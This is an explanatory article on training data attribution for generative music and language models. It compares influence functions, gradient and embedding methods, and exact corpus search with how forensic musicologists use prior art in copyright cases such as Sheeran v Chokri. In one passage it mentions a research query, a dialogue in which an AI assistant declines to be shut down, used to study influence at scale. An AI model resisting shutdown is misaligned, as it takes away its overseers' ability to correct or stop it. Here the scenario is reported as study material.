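# Telling distinctive borrowing from common building blocks in training data attribution

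## What the question is and what attribution scores measure

Training data attribution estimates which training examples a given output of a machine learning model depends on. Developers use it to debug models and clean training sets. It could also be a basis for paying the people whose work was used to train a generative model, but this use raises a problem long familiar from copyright disputes. Two works can share material because one borrowed from the other or because both used common building blocks.

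Suppose a company trains a music model on a large catalogue of recordings, and the model generates a song. A songwriter with a track in the catalogue hears the song and recognises that its chorus has the same loop of four chords as her track (C major, G major, A minor, F major) and the same 16-note melody over it, in the same rhythm. Did the model take the loop from her track, and did it take the melody?

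Suppose we knew the full history of the loop and the melody. The loop appears in thousands of tracks in the catalogue, by writers who mostly never heard one another's music. The melody appears only in her track and in two cover versions of it. The melody is then distinctive content, which is material that occurs in one work, or in works that copied it from that one. The loop is a common building block, which is material that occurs in many works that did not take it from each other.

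Both definitions depend on who copied whom, so a raw count can mislead. If fans had reposted her track a thousand times, the melody would occur a thousand times and still be distinctive. Whether something is distinctive also depends on how specifically it is described. The first three notes of her melody are probably in many songs, but the loop played in an unusual rhythm on an unusual instrument could be unique to her.

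### Similarity, dependence and rarity

People who ask whether a model "took" something from a track tend to mix up three questions: similarity, dependence and rarity. Similarity is how alike the generated song and the track are, by ear or by some measure, and judging it doesn't require access to the model. Dependence is whether the output would have been less probable if the track had not been in the training data. Rarity depends on how many other works contain the shared element without having copied it from one another.

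In the songwriter's case, the answers differ. The loop matches perfectly, but its presence in the output depends very little on her track, since the model would have learned the same progression from thousands of others. The melody also matches and is rare, which makes dependence likely but doesn't prove it, because a model can produce a 16-note tune by chance if the tune follows common patterns. If the original were removed from training, the model would still learn the melody from the covers, so the output might barely change even though the tune is the songwriter's own.

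Copyright analysis centres on similarity. In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that this misses how a generative model uses its data, and they propose the term "functional dependency" for the relation of a model or its outputs to the training data. They cite earlier work on music generation in which similarity was, on average, a poor match for influence, which is how much a model's output would change if a training example were removed or given more weight. The two measures agreed on the most influential tracks, but some tracks that resembled the output had negative influence, meaning the output would have been more probable without them.

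Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. They found that some training images of a 7 made the classifier less likely to recognise a particular test image of a 7, because these images were very different from the test image as inputs to the classifier, even though they had the same label.

Language models show the same gap. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the ones that influenced an 8-billion-parameter model's predictions on 5,415 facts (*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, 2024). They compared BM25, a text search method that ranks documents by shared words and gives rare words more weight, with TrackStar, their own gradient-based method. BM25 was much better at finding sentences that state the fact,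 with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.592 against TrackStar's 0.365 (a score of 1 would mean that such a sentence always came first).

They then gave the model one extra training step on each retrieved sentence and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. BM25's sentences raised it by 0.41% and TrackStar's by 0.90%. Even sentences already labelled as stating the fact raised it by only 0.52%. An extra step at the end of training is an imperfect measure of a sentence's effect during training, because the probability has little room to rise if it is already high. Still, the passages that contain the answer are often not the ones that make the model more likely to give it.

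### From retraining to a formula

The direct way to measure dependence is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing the songwriter's track, retraining the model from scratch, and measuring how much less probable the generated song becomes. Doing this for a whole catalogue takes one full training run per track. The result is also noisy, because two runs on identical data differ by chance. Averaging over many runs reduces the noise, and researchers do this to measure counterfactual memorization, which is how much better a model predicts an example when that example was in its training data. Large models take too much compute to retrain repeatedly, so the usual substitute is a formula with three components.

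The loss measures how badly a model predicts an example. Many music models, like language models, produce a sequence of tokens (small units of sound or text). Their usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the sequence. A low loss on the generated song means the model assigns it a high probability.

The gradient is a list with one entry for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If the gradients of the songwriter's track and the generated song point the same way, a training step on the track also lowers the loss on the song. The dot product of the two gradients measures this effect, and is calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and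 adding up the products.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it describes how the loss curves as the parameters change. The loss rises steeply in directions where a small change either way would worsen predictions on many training examples. Other directions are nearly flat because they affect few examples.

Koh and Liang brought these together for neural networks by borrowing the influence function from robust statistics. Instead of removing the track, call it z, they give it a tiny extra weight ε in the training loss. At the new optimum the gradient of the reweighted loss must again be zero. Differentiating that condition gives the rate at which the parameters move as ε grows: −H⁻¹∇L(z), where H is the Hessian and ∇L(z) the gradient of the loss on the track. The chain rule converts this movement into a change in the loss on the query q, which is the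 output, or the part of an output, whose origin somebody wants to trace. Removing one track out of n amounts to setting ε to −1/n. Removal therefore changes the loss on the query by roughly 1/n times

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The sign of an influence score can be confusing because papers use different conventions. Koh and Liang put a minus in front of the score because they measure how giving a training example more weight affects the loss. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains that in this convention a negative value marks a helpful training example and a positive value a harmful one. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) drops the minus, so a high score marks an example whose removal would make the query less probable.

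The query gradient identifies the parameter changes that affect this output. The training gradient gives the direction and strength of the track's push on the parameters. Tracks that the model predicts badly push harder, which is one reason outliers can dominate a ranking. The inverse Hessian measures what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points. It shrinks directions that many examples constrain and enlarges directions that few examples constrain.

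A toy calculation shows why that matters for the songwriter. Suppose a model has only two directions, one for the loop with curvature 100 and one for the melody with curvature 1, and both gradients have a component of 1 in each. The plain dot product is 1 + 1 = 2, and half of it comes from the loop. The inverse Hessian divides the loop's term by 100, so the score becomes 0.01 + 1 = 1.01, nearly all of it from the melody. Real networks don't separate loop and melody this neatly, and several methods also correct for what many examples share.

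The derivation assumes that training reached a single lowest point, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. The formula works well when this holds. Koh and Liang took the 500 most influential images for one test digit in a simple classifier, retrained without each one in turn, and found that the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. Large neural networks violate the assumption because developers rarely train them to convergence, and the loss surface has flat and downward-curving directions in which the inverse is unstable or does not exist.

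The usual fix is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a related matrix that never curves downwards, and add a small constant along its diagonal so that an inverse always exists. This changes what the score estimates. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied the technique to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They acknowledge that scores for neural networks match real retraining poorly, and instead interpret the scores as estimates of how the model would respond to extra weight on an example while its parameters and its other predictions stay close to where they are. A high score for the songwriter's track is therefore weaker evidence than a retrained model would be. Researchers check their scores with a deletion test, in which they remove a batch of high-scoring examples, retrain, and compare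 the result with that of removing a random batch of the same size.

### The families of methods

A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries. The larger version of MusicGen, one of the text-to-music models that Han and colleagues tested, has 3.3 billion parameters, so its Hessian would have about 10¹⁹ entries. That is too large to store, let alone invert, and most of the named methods are ways to avoid doing either.

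Leaving out the Hessian takes the least compute. GradDot scores a training example by the dot product of its gradient with the query's gradient. GradCos uses the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so an unusually long gradient doesn't raise an example's score. TracIn adds up such dot products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, so its scores reflect some of what the model learned early on.

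TRAK, EK-FAC and LoGra keep the curvature correction in approximate form:

- TRAK compresses the gradients by random projection and reweights their products with a small matrix computed from all the compressed training gradients. It can average its scores over several trained models.
- EK-FAC handles each layer of the network separately. It builds the layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the gradients flowing back into it, and then corrects the amount of curvature along the main directions.
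- LoGra also works layer by layer, using the covariance of compressed gradients.

Other methods need no gradients. Exact text matching looks for stretches of the output that occur word for word in the corpus, and BM25 ranks documents by weighted word overlap. Embedding similarity uses a neural network to turn the output and a training example into vectors, then compares them. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes RepSim among its baselines, which takes the vectors from the model under study. Other versions use a separate encoder. Han and colleagues point out that, for music, a separate audio encoder captures the aspects of musical similarity it is sensitive to, not the causal effect of a track on the output.

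The families of methods are poor substitutes for one another. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models, scoring 1,000 training documents for each. The correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based rankings was negligible. They also used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family. Across families, only word overlap paired with embeddings exceeded 65%. An attribution score is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

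### Verbatim matching and gradient-based attribution

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) divides the field into two approaches, which it treats as complementary. Verbatim attribution finds exact or near-exact matches between an output and the corpus, to investigate whether the model answered by rote memorisation of a training sample. Gradient-based attribution estimates the effect of training samples on parameters and predictions, to assess how much a given sample influenced a given behaviour.

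Its main example of verbatim matching is OLMoTrace, which searches trillions of tokens using a suffix array. This is an index of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so searching it is much like looking up a word in a dictionary. For each word of the output, OLMoTrace finds the longest run of text that starts there and also occurs in the corpus. It then discards any run that lies inside a longer one.

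Matching of this kind helps little when a model has combined or transformed its sources. In the survey's example, a model had to translate a short text about a dog and a frisbee into Chinese. Influence functions found an English–Chinese parallel text about a pop singer's career, which shares no subject with the query but could well have helped the model learn to translate. Grosse and colleagues saw a similar effect grow with model size. Their query was a dialogue in which an AI assistant declines to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top training sequences merely shared words with the query, such as "continue" and "existing". The 52-billion-parameter model's top sequences were related to the query by theme, and one described a man struggling to survive in a desert.

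An exact match proves that a string is in the corpus, but it can't by itself answer the survey's question about rote memorisation. Written out as symbols, the songwriter's loop would match thousands of tracks exactly, and none of those matches would be evidence of borrowing. The melody would match only three tracks, her own and the two covers, which is much stronger evidence. Exact matching can also miss altered copies. If the model had moved the tune up a tone, a search for the same note names would find nothing.

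Gradient scores have a different weakness, which is that they don't show why an example scored high. Each score applies to a whole training example, which is a ten-second segment of audio in the experiments of Han and colleagues. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that a high score may come from another feature that the example shares with the query and that only happens to occur alongside the feature of interest. The songwriter's track could score high because of its tempo or its drum sound.

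An analyst can narrow this down by computing the query's loss over the melody's tokens alone. Another way is to split a training document's score into contributions from its individual tokens, as Yu and colleagues do, which would show whether the score comes mostly from the bars with the melody. Citing Grosse and colleagues, they caution that a token's contribution is not the effect of deleting that token, because the network's signals at that point also carry the context before it.

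None of this establishes how rare a musical feature is. The inverse Hessian comes closest because it discounts directions that many training examples constrain, but a thousand reposts of one track can constrain a direction just as a thousand unrelated songs can. Whether the writers of those songs copied each other is a question of musical history, which forensic musicologists investigate by examining earlier works.

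## How forensic musicologists show that a shared passage is common

Forensic musicologists are music experts who give evidence in copyright disputes. Only a few dozen people identify as one, and fewer than ten appear regularly in litigation, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *When Prior Art Applies to Copyright Law*. To show that two works share stock material, they look for prior art, meaning earlier works that contain the disputed element. The term comes from patent law, where an invention must be new compared with everything already known.

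The search needs only the two works and a body of other music, so an expert could do it for the songwriter's loop and melody without access to the model.

### From two recordings to a list of earlier works

The expert first transcribes both passages and moves them into the same key to compare them note by note. This takes judgement, because a singer's slide between two notes may be part of the tune or a habit of performance. The law can also limit what the expert can use. If a writer registered a song under the US Copyright Act of 1909, protection covers only the sheet music deposited with the Copyright Office, according to Justia's summary of a case about Marvin Gaye's "Let's Get It On". A bass line that appears only on the recording is therefore not part of the protected work.

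Next comes a list of what the passages share in melody, harmony, rhythm and lyrics, and often in the sound of the instruments. Wilson (2024), in *The Case for Common Property in Musical Objects*, gives the list from *Gray v. Perry*, a case that became *Gray v. Hudson* on appeal. The rapper Marcus Gray claimed that Katy Perry's "Dark Horse" (2013) copied an ostinato, a short phrase that repeats, from his "Joyful Noise" (2008). His expert found nine similarities between the two phrases:

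- the minor scale
- the length of eight notes
- the sequence of pitches
- the melodic shape
- the rhythm of eighth notes
- the even spacing of those notes
- the use of the phrase as an ostinato
- the "pingy" synthesizer sound
- the place of the phrase in the texture of the song

Several of these nine features overlap, so fewer than nine are independent. A row of eighth notes is normally evenly spaced, and a sequence of pitches largely fixes the melodic shape.

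The expert then searches earlier music for each element. In Gray's case, musicologists who filed a brief supporting Perry searched Theme Finder, a collection of melodies, and found versions of the ostinato in more than 2,000 compositions, including a minuet from Rameau's opera *Platée* (1745), a traditional Chinese song and a trio by Alessandro Besozzi.

After the search, the expert sets aside whatever is commonplace and assesses what remains, piece by piece and in combination. In Gray's case, little remained. A jury awarded him $2.8 million in 2019, but the trial judge overturned the verdict in 2020, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed in 2022. The appeal judges described the points of similarity as common "building blocks" and found their combination to be little more than two notes of a descending minor scale with some repetition.

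Experts don't always keep these steps apart. A practitioner writing on Musicologize, a site about forensic musicology, says that shared scales and arpeggios are "effectively grayed out in my mind from the start". He reasons that courts usually have to infer from the similarity that the defendant had heard the earlier song. Shared stock material is weak evidence of that, so the expert has to think about originality while still listing what the songs share.

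### Where experts search and what counts as a match

Some of the sources are reference works. A theme dictionary lists short melodies by their notes, so readers can look up a tune. An incipit catalogue records the opening notes of each piece, so it is quick to search but useless for finding a figure that first appears in the chorus. Published song collections contain whole songs. GW Law's *New Technology* discusses search engines that retrieve prior art from digital collections of themes and of full scores.

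An instruction book that teaches a chord progression as a popular one is evidence that musicians in general already knew it, whereas a song that uses the progression is only one instance of it. A defence expert in the "Let's Get It On" litigation cited two such books, *Money Chords*, a songwriter's sourcebook of popular progressions, and *Guitar for Advanced Beginners*.

Experts also rely heavily on memory. A would-be plaintiff approached the musicologist E. Michael Harrington about Ed Sheeran's "Thinking Out Loud". Harrington told Berklee Online, in *Inside the Ed Sheeran Copyright Case*, that he gave the man about 30 songs with the same chord progression and advised him not to sue.

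Experts can reasonably use memory to find earlier examples of a passage, because anyone can check the examples they name, but memory is a bad way to show that none exist. In litigation over the dembow rhythm in reggaeton, the judge did not let the producer Cleveland Browne or the mixing engineer Lynford Marshall give expert opinion that no earlier work had the pattern. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Browne v. Donalds* (2026), he reasoned that their long experience of reggae and dancehall made them credible witnesses to how they had made the record, but was no substitute for a reliable method.

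A good example is an earlier song with the same notes or chords, the same rhythm, and the same placement in the bar and in the song. Few examples match in every respect. How much a mismatch matters depends on what the claimant says the other side took. An earlier song that changes chords at different moments still counts if the claim is only about four chords in a certain order, but not if it is about those chords in a particular rhythm.

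### Ownership and innocent explanation

Prior art can help a defendant by showing that the element is not protected, either because the claimant took it from somewhere else or because it is too ordinary for anyone to own. It can also offer an innocent explanation of the similarity. The defendant may have learned the element from an older song or from the genre at large, or may have come up with it independently, as other writers evidently had.

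To count against the claimant's ownership, an example has to be older than the claimant's work. To serve as an innocent explanation, it only has to be older than the defendant's work, provided that its writer didn't take the element from the claimant. For a generative model's output, every track in the training data is old enough to serve as an innocent explanation. The model could have learned the loop from a song released five years after the songwriter's just as well as from one released five years before.

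In legal theory, copyright ownership shouldn't depend much on prior art. Two people who independently write the same tune can each hold a copyright in it, so resemblance to an older song doesn't count against a copyright unless the writer copied that song. Fishman and Garcia (2023), in *Authoring Prior Art*, found that practice in music cases has moved away from this theory. Parties increasingly discuss earlier works, and judges increasingly hold it against them if they don't. Fishman and Garcia attribute much of the change to expert witnesses, who see prior art research as a major part of their job.

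On Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, a review of the article mentions a judge who dismissed a claim because the plaintiff's expert had provided no information about prior art, while the defendant's expert had cited three earlier songs. The review also describes the legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet's proposal to place the claimant's work among earlier works and ask whether the accused work is any closer to the claimant's than to the others. This question is helpful for attribution too, because a generated melody that is no closer to the songwriter's tune than to fifty others gives little reason to single hers out.

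### *Sheeran v Chokri*: a rising scale

Ed Sheeran and his co-writers asked the High Court in London to declare that "Shape of You" (2017) did not infringe "Oh Why" (2015), a song by Sami Chokri and Ross O'Donoghue. The dispute was about one passage in each song. After the chorus of "Shape of You", voices sing "Oh I" over and over to a rising tune, and the chorus of "Oh Why" does nearly the same with its title words.

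Mr Justice Zacaroli (2022), in *Sheeran & Ors v Chokri & Ors*, set the two passages side by side in A minor. Both climb the first four notes of the minor pentatonic scale, a five-note scale used throughout pop, rock, folk and blues. Sheeran's phrase is A-A, C-C, D-D, E-E, and Chokri's is the same but ends on a single E. Both are vocal chants doubled an octave apart that serve as the "call" in a call and response, and their words, "Oh I" and "Oh why", sound the same when sung.

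The experts disagreed about the differences. Christian Siddell, for Chokri's side, left a short B between the A and the C out of his transcription because he considered it a feature of the performance. The judge, Zacaroli, could hear it every time and treated it as part of the tune. "Oh Why" also begins with a short rest, which pushes the word "why" onto the beat. Siddell thought listeners would hardly notice this. Zacaroli thought the stress on "why" was fundamental to the mood of the song, since it leads into a question.

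Anthony Ricigliano, for Sheeran's side, looked for other possible sources of the phrase and found some in "Shape of You" itself. Its looped bass line runs E, A, C, D, so anyone improvising over the loop would hear A, C, D, E repeatedly. Siddell replied that this was a bass line and not a melody. The judge accepted this but still found it unsurprising that the singers sang the notes that were playing in the room.

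Ricigliano's examples from other songs were close but imperfect matches. Britney Spears's "(You Drive Me) Crazy" has exactly the same tune, and the guitar riff in Led Zeppelin's "Heartbreaker" has it without the final E. None of his examples had the exact pattern within a single bar. Chokri's lawyers argued that nothing comparable had appeared in 250 years.

Zacaroli did not require an exact match. Only two notes lie between A and E in this scale, so there are few ways to get from one to the other, and he found "nothing original" in Sheeran's use of the pattern. Chokri's side argued that the phrases also shared a rhythm, a chant, octave harmonies and vowel sounds, and that so many shared features together pointed to copying. The judge answered that each was commonplace and could readily be explained by Sheeran's earlier work or the rest of the song.

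Zacaroli also relied on evidence other than prior art when he found that Sheeran had not copied "Oh Why". A voice note from the writing session recorded Sheeran singing the tune to "heya" before he settled on "Oh I", and he and a co-writer remembered worrying that it resembled Blackstreet's "No Diggity". There was also no good evidence that Sheeran had ever heard "Oh Why", which had 12,914 views on YouTube after more than two years. Zacaroli said that limited evidence of access may be enough when the original is intricate and the copy very close, but not when the original is simple and made of common elements.

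The earlier songs therefore served mainly to make coincidence plausible, which even inexact examples can do. For a generated song, the list of training data may settle the question of access immediately. But there are no voice notes, so an investigator has to look in the model and its training data for evidence of where the phrase came from.

### *Structured Asset Sales v. Sheeran*: four chords and their timing

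In a US case over "Thinking Out Loud" (2014), which Sheeran wrote with Amy Wadge, prior art counted directly against ownership. The plaintiff, Structured Asset Sales, buys shares of song royalties and owned a ninth of those from "Let's Get It On" (1973). It claimed that Sheeran's song had the same combination of a four-chord progression and harmonic rhythm (the timing of the chord changes). The firm accepted that neither element was protected on its own.

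The counts of other songs come from the defence experts' reports and appear in the trial court's opinion, *Structured Asset Sales, LLC v. Sheeran* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2023).

| Shared element | Songs before "Let's Get It On" | Songs between it and "Thinking Out Loud" |
|---|---|---|
| Chord progression | at least 29 | 23 |
| Harmonic rhythm | at least 8 | 15 |
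| Both together | at least 4 | at least 2 |

The four earlier songs with both the chords and the timing were "Georgy Girl", "Since I Lost My Baby", "Downtown" and "Get Off Of My Cloud". They matter most because the claim was about the combination. Twenty-nine songs with the chords and eight with the timing would not have answered it alone, since the two lists might not have overlapped.

The plaintiff's expert, John Covach, did not dispute that the four songs used the combination, but argued that other versions of them, which might be more popular, did not. His argument doesn't support the claim of ownership, because an obscure recording from before 1973 still came first. It would weaken an innocent explanation, though, since Sheeran is less likely to have learned the pattern from a version that few people know.

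The judge, Louis Stanton, wrote that the songs released after 1973 had no bearing on whether the combination was original in "Let's Get It On", though they did illustrate that songwriters had combined the two elements in the same way for years. He also noted that Sheeran had used the harmonic rhythm, or something similar, in at least twenty of his earlier songs, and that Wadge had used a nearly identical combination in one of hers.

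Stanton first left the question for trial but changed his mind in May 2023. He compared a protected combination to a mosaic of unprotected chips, which "needs a number of them: not one or two". He thought the chords and their timing in this case more or less merged into a single element.

The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal on November 1, 2024. According to Justia, the court held that even the combination was too unoriginal to protect and had appeared in well-known songs before "Let's Get It On". The judges added that two songs with similar chords and harmonic rhythm may well have a similar sound and feel, but that this similarity is not enough for infringement. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

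### Common parts in an uncommon combination

A small enough piece of almost any tune is stock material, like the first three notes of the songwriter's melody. In *Swirsky v. Carey* (2004), the Ninth Circuit warned that examining a song's elements one at a time, without also considering them together, gives "an incomplete and distorted musicological analysis".

Common features can form a rare combination. If five features each appeared in one song in 20, and occurred independently, all five would appear together in one song in 3.2 million. But musical features are rarely independent. Writers who choose a certain progression also tend to choose certain rhythms and tempos, so the combination could be far more common than that. An expert can't work out how common it is from the separate counts, and has to search for the combination itself.

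US courts mostly count the elements instead. In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), about Spirit's "Taurus" and Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven", the Ninth Circuit held that a combination of unprotected elements is protected only if the elements are "numerous enough" and their selection and arrangement original enough. It also refused to let a plaintiff present scattered similarities as a combination. No fixed number is sufficient. Stanton cites one music case in which four commonplace elements were too few and another in which even eight did not qualify for protection.

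The number of elements in a combination is a poor measure of its rarity, though counting them may be a workable legal rule. Two features can form a pairing that nobody has used before, and a set of eight can be standard in a genre. A legal finding that a combination is unprotected therefore doesn't always mean that it is common, and anyone judging whether a passage is distinctive should use such findings with care.

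The dembow litigation is the largest recent dispute of this kind. Browne and the heirs of Wycliffe "Steely" Johnson say that the percussion pattern heard throughout reggaeton comes from "Fish Market", a track the two men made in 1989. Their claim covers nearly 2,000 tracks, including "Despacito", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Bad Bunny wins crucial reggaeton 'dembow' rhythm ruling*. In the description Loeb & Loeb quotes, kick, snare, hi-hat and tambourine play throughout every bar, a synthesized tom and a bass note play on the first and third beats, and timbales play a roll at the end of every second bar.

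Complete Music Update (2026) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyer told Billboard nobody had found the seven elements combined in this way in any work before "Fish Market". La Nación's *Juez federal rechaza reconsiderar demanda contra Bad Bunny* reports that the defendants argued the elements belong to numerous other works. Both statements could be true, since elements that are common individually can be combined in a new way.

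In July 2026, Judge André Birotte Jr. decided that a jury would have to settle the reggaeton case because the experts disagreed about which elements were in the recordings, how they functioned, and whether they were commonplace. In *The Reggaeton Case Survives Again, And Nothing About It Got Better* (2026), the forensic musicologist Brian McBrearty complained that the 44-page order didn't rule any element protectable or unprotectable.

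On September 1 Birotte reversed himself because he concluded that the plaintiffs had not identified any single work of theirs that contained the whole combination, and that they could not assemble that combination from pieces of several works. He refused to reconsider at a hearing on December 4. *Judge Denies Reconsideration in Reggaeton Dembow Copyright Case* (Costa, 2026) reports that a defence lawyer at the hearing called the plaintiffs' transcription an "amalgam", citing Browne's own testimony that a later mix, "Pounder (Dub Mix II)", joined two separate sections of "Fish Market". The plaintiffs' lawyer maintained that the transcription matched what they had deposited with the Copyright Office.

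The remaining claims are about songs that allegedly sampled the recording directly. Birotte acknowledged that the Ninth Circuit might disagree with him. He has not ruled on whether the rhythm is original. McBrearty stressed in *Baby step in the right direction for the Reggaeton Case* (2026) that the September decision is not a finding that the rhythm's elements are commonplace.

An analyst of training data likewise has to define the element before searching for it and check that it occurs in its alleged source. Later borrowings can also inflate a count, just as reposts can. If the plaintiffs are right about the history, nearly 2,000 tracks took the rhythm from "Fish Market", directly or through one another, and it would still be distinctive. Only earlier works, or later ones that demonstrably did not get the rhythm from that record, would show that it is a common building block.

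### Objections to the searches

One objection is that each side picks its own examples. Van Vleet, in *Musical Borrowing*, summarises an article by the musicologist Katherine Leo, who describes prior art in court as "selected bodies" of earlier music. Plaintiffs generally use it to show that their song was original, and defendants to show that both songs are generic. Few people do the selecting. The fifty expert reports that Fishman and Garcia analysed came from ten experts, one of whom wrote 23 of the 29 reports for the defence. Some of the experts Fishman and Garcia interviewed also had views about which kinds of expression deserve protection, which could affect how hard they look for precedents.

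The usual reply is that the other side can and does check each example. Plaintiffs' experts argue that the examples aren't similar enough, and rarely that prior art is irrelevant. I think checking mostly works for the claim that an element existed before, because one good example proves it however the expert found it. It works less well for claims about how common an element is, because thirty examples could be all there are or just the first thirty that came to mind.

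Another objection is that the examples are often inexact. In a separate suit over the same two songs, Sheeran performed a medley in court to show how many songs use the same chords. The plaintiff lost that suit in 2023 (GW Law's *Griffin v. Sheeran* covers the history). Sheeran later repeated the medley, which included "Have I Told You Lately", "My Girl" and "You're Still The One", on Howard Stern's radio show. He told Stern that his side had found 101 songs, MusicRadar reported.

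By the time of the trial, however, the claim had narrowed to the same chords in the same rhythm. McBrearty (2023), in *Could Ed Sheeran's in-court medley have backfired?*, checked songs of this kind and found that most don't rebut it. "Have I Told You Lately" and "You're Still The One" match, but they date from the 1980s and 1990s, after "Let's Get It On". "People Get Ready" and "Just Like A Woman" are old enough but don't match. "Georgy Girl" meets every condition, and he called it "pretty water-tight".

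McBrearty still thought that the medley made a valid broader point about how alike songs can be, and that most listeners wouldn't notice the mismatches. That calls for caution, because a jury could mistake several partial matches for proof. Yen (2024), in *The Evidentiary Use and Misuse of Forensic Musicology in Copyright Litigation*, argues that courts already misuse musicologists' testimony and confuse juries, although he accepts that experts can help jurors judge whether similarities suggest copying. A simple safeguard is to record each example's date and which of the claimed features it has, and to give one full match more weight than many partial ones.

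The hardest objection to answer is that experts report how many examples they found but not how many works they searched. Without the second number, readers can't calculate the base rate, which is the share of unrelated works that contain the element. Suppose a copyist would always reproduce the element, and a writer who had never heard the claimant's song would use it with probability p. Finding the element in the defendant's song then multiplies the odds of copying by 1/p. If 2,000 matches came from a collection of 20,000 melodies, p would be 0.1 and the odds would rise tenfold. If the same 2,000 matches came from 20 million melodies, p would be 0.0001 and the odds would rise by a factor of 10,000.

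The choice of collection also matters, because a rate taken from eighteenth-century minuets is a poor guide to what a hip-hop producer would write in 2008. However, old and distant examples are more likely to be independent sources, meaning works that contain an element without having copied it from another work being counted. Rameau and the singers of a Chinese folk song probably didn't get their tune from each other. Twenty-nine pop songs by writers who listened to the same radio stations may include fewer than 29 independent sources.

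A court can often decide a case without a base rate, since a few exact earlier examples may be enough to defeat a claim of ownership. Attribution depends much more on the base rate, because the question is how likely the model was to produce the passage without this track. The training corpus has a known size, so anyone with access to it can compute how often a melody occurs there instead of relying on the examples an expert happened to find.

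## Counting how common a passage is in the training corpus

A count over the training corpus depends on what the analyst treats as one unit, how much a match may vary, which corpus the search covers, and how much weight rare elements get.

### What counts as a match

In text, the unit counted is usually a run of words or tokens. In melodies, researchers often count runs of intervals (the number of semitones from each note to the next), so that a change of key doesn't hide a match. "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" begins 0, +7, 0, +2, 0, −2 in every key. Chords similarly need to be converted to positions within the key, and the analyst also has to decide whether loops that differ only in their starting point count as the same. The songwriter's loop (C major, G major, A minor, F major) is the same cycle as A minor, F major, C major, G major, and counting them together would add many tracks to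 the total.

The result can depend on the length of the unit counted. Frieler and Müllensiefen (2020), in *Neue Entwicklungen in der forensischen Musikpsychologie*, report that pop melodies in a corpus they studied consisted entirely of short snippets that occur in many other songs, especially when they ignored rhythm. Searching for three-note patterns would therefore make any pop tune look like stock material, while searching for whole choruses would make nearly every tune look unique. The sensible unit is the passage the claim is about, which for the songwriter is all 16 notes.

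Small changes disrupt exact matching more in longer passages. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace, an exact-match search tool, on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many files share. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on stretches of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable, but on stretches of more than 15 tokens its mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 percentage points lower than the rival's. Looser matching would find the altered copies, but it would also return more coincidental matches.

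The right corpus for attribution is the model's own training data, including any data developers added in later stages of training. Most companies keep this data private, so outsiders have to search a substitute. A passage missing from the substitute may still be in the training data, and a small substitute can't measure rarity well. If one song in 10,000 contains a pattern, a collection of 14,000 songs should have one or two examples, so the pattern is hard to tell apart from one that is unique to a single song.

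### Giving rare elements more weight

The standard weight for rarity is inverse document frequency, or IDF:

IDF(t) = log(N / n)

Here t is the element, N is the number of documents in the corpus, and n is the number that contain t. Suppose the catalogue has a million tracks, with the songwriter's loop in 5,000 and her melody in three. With logarithms to base 10, the loop's weight is log(200) = 2.3 and the melody's is log(333,333) = 5.5. An element that occurs in every track has a weight of zero. Because n is the number of documents, a track that repeats the melody eight times still counts once.

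BM25, the text search method, gives each word of the query an IDF weight and adds up the results for each document:

score(D) = Σ IDF(w) × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b × length of D / average length))

In this formula, f is the number of times the word w occurs in document D, and k and b are constants that the user sets. The fraction grows as a word recurs but never exceeds k + 1, which limits how much repeating one word can raise a document's score. The part with b reduces the advantage that long documents get from having more words. Many versions of BM25 adjust the IDF formula slightly.

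BM25 weighs words one at a time and ignores their order, so a sentence made entirely of everyday words gets a low score even if only one person ever wrote it. BM25 can help find candidate sources, but to learn how rare a passage is, the analyst has to count how often the passage itself appears in the corpus.

### Exact search in trillions of tokens

*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that counts how often a phrase occurs in a text corpus. It uses a suffix array, an index of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the index, so the engine can count them by finding only the first and the last. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count took less than 20 milliseconds on average. The engine counts occurrences, so the analyst still has to convert the result into a number of documents.

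The infini-gram index takes up 7 bytes per token. OLMoTrace, which builds on infini-gram, covers the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train the language model OLMo 2 32B, so its index would need about 32 terabytes at that rate. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) ran it on an ordinary server with 40 terabytes of solid-state disk, and tracing a response took 4.5 seconds on average.

OLMoTrace finds the longest match starting at a given word by looking up the rest of the response from that word on. This text is almost never in the corpus in full, but the search ends at the place in the index where it would have been. One of the two entries next to that place must share the longest opening with the text. Each word therefore needs only one lookup, and the lookups can run in parallel.

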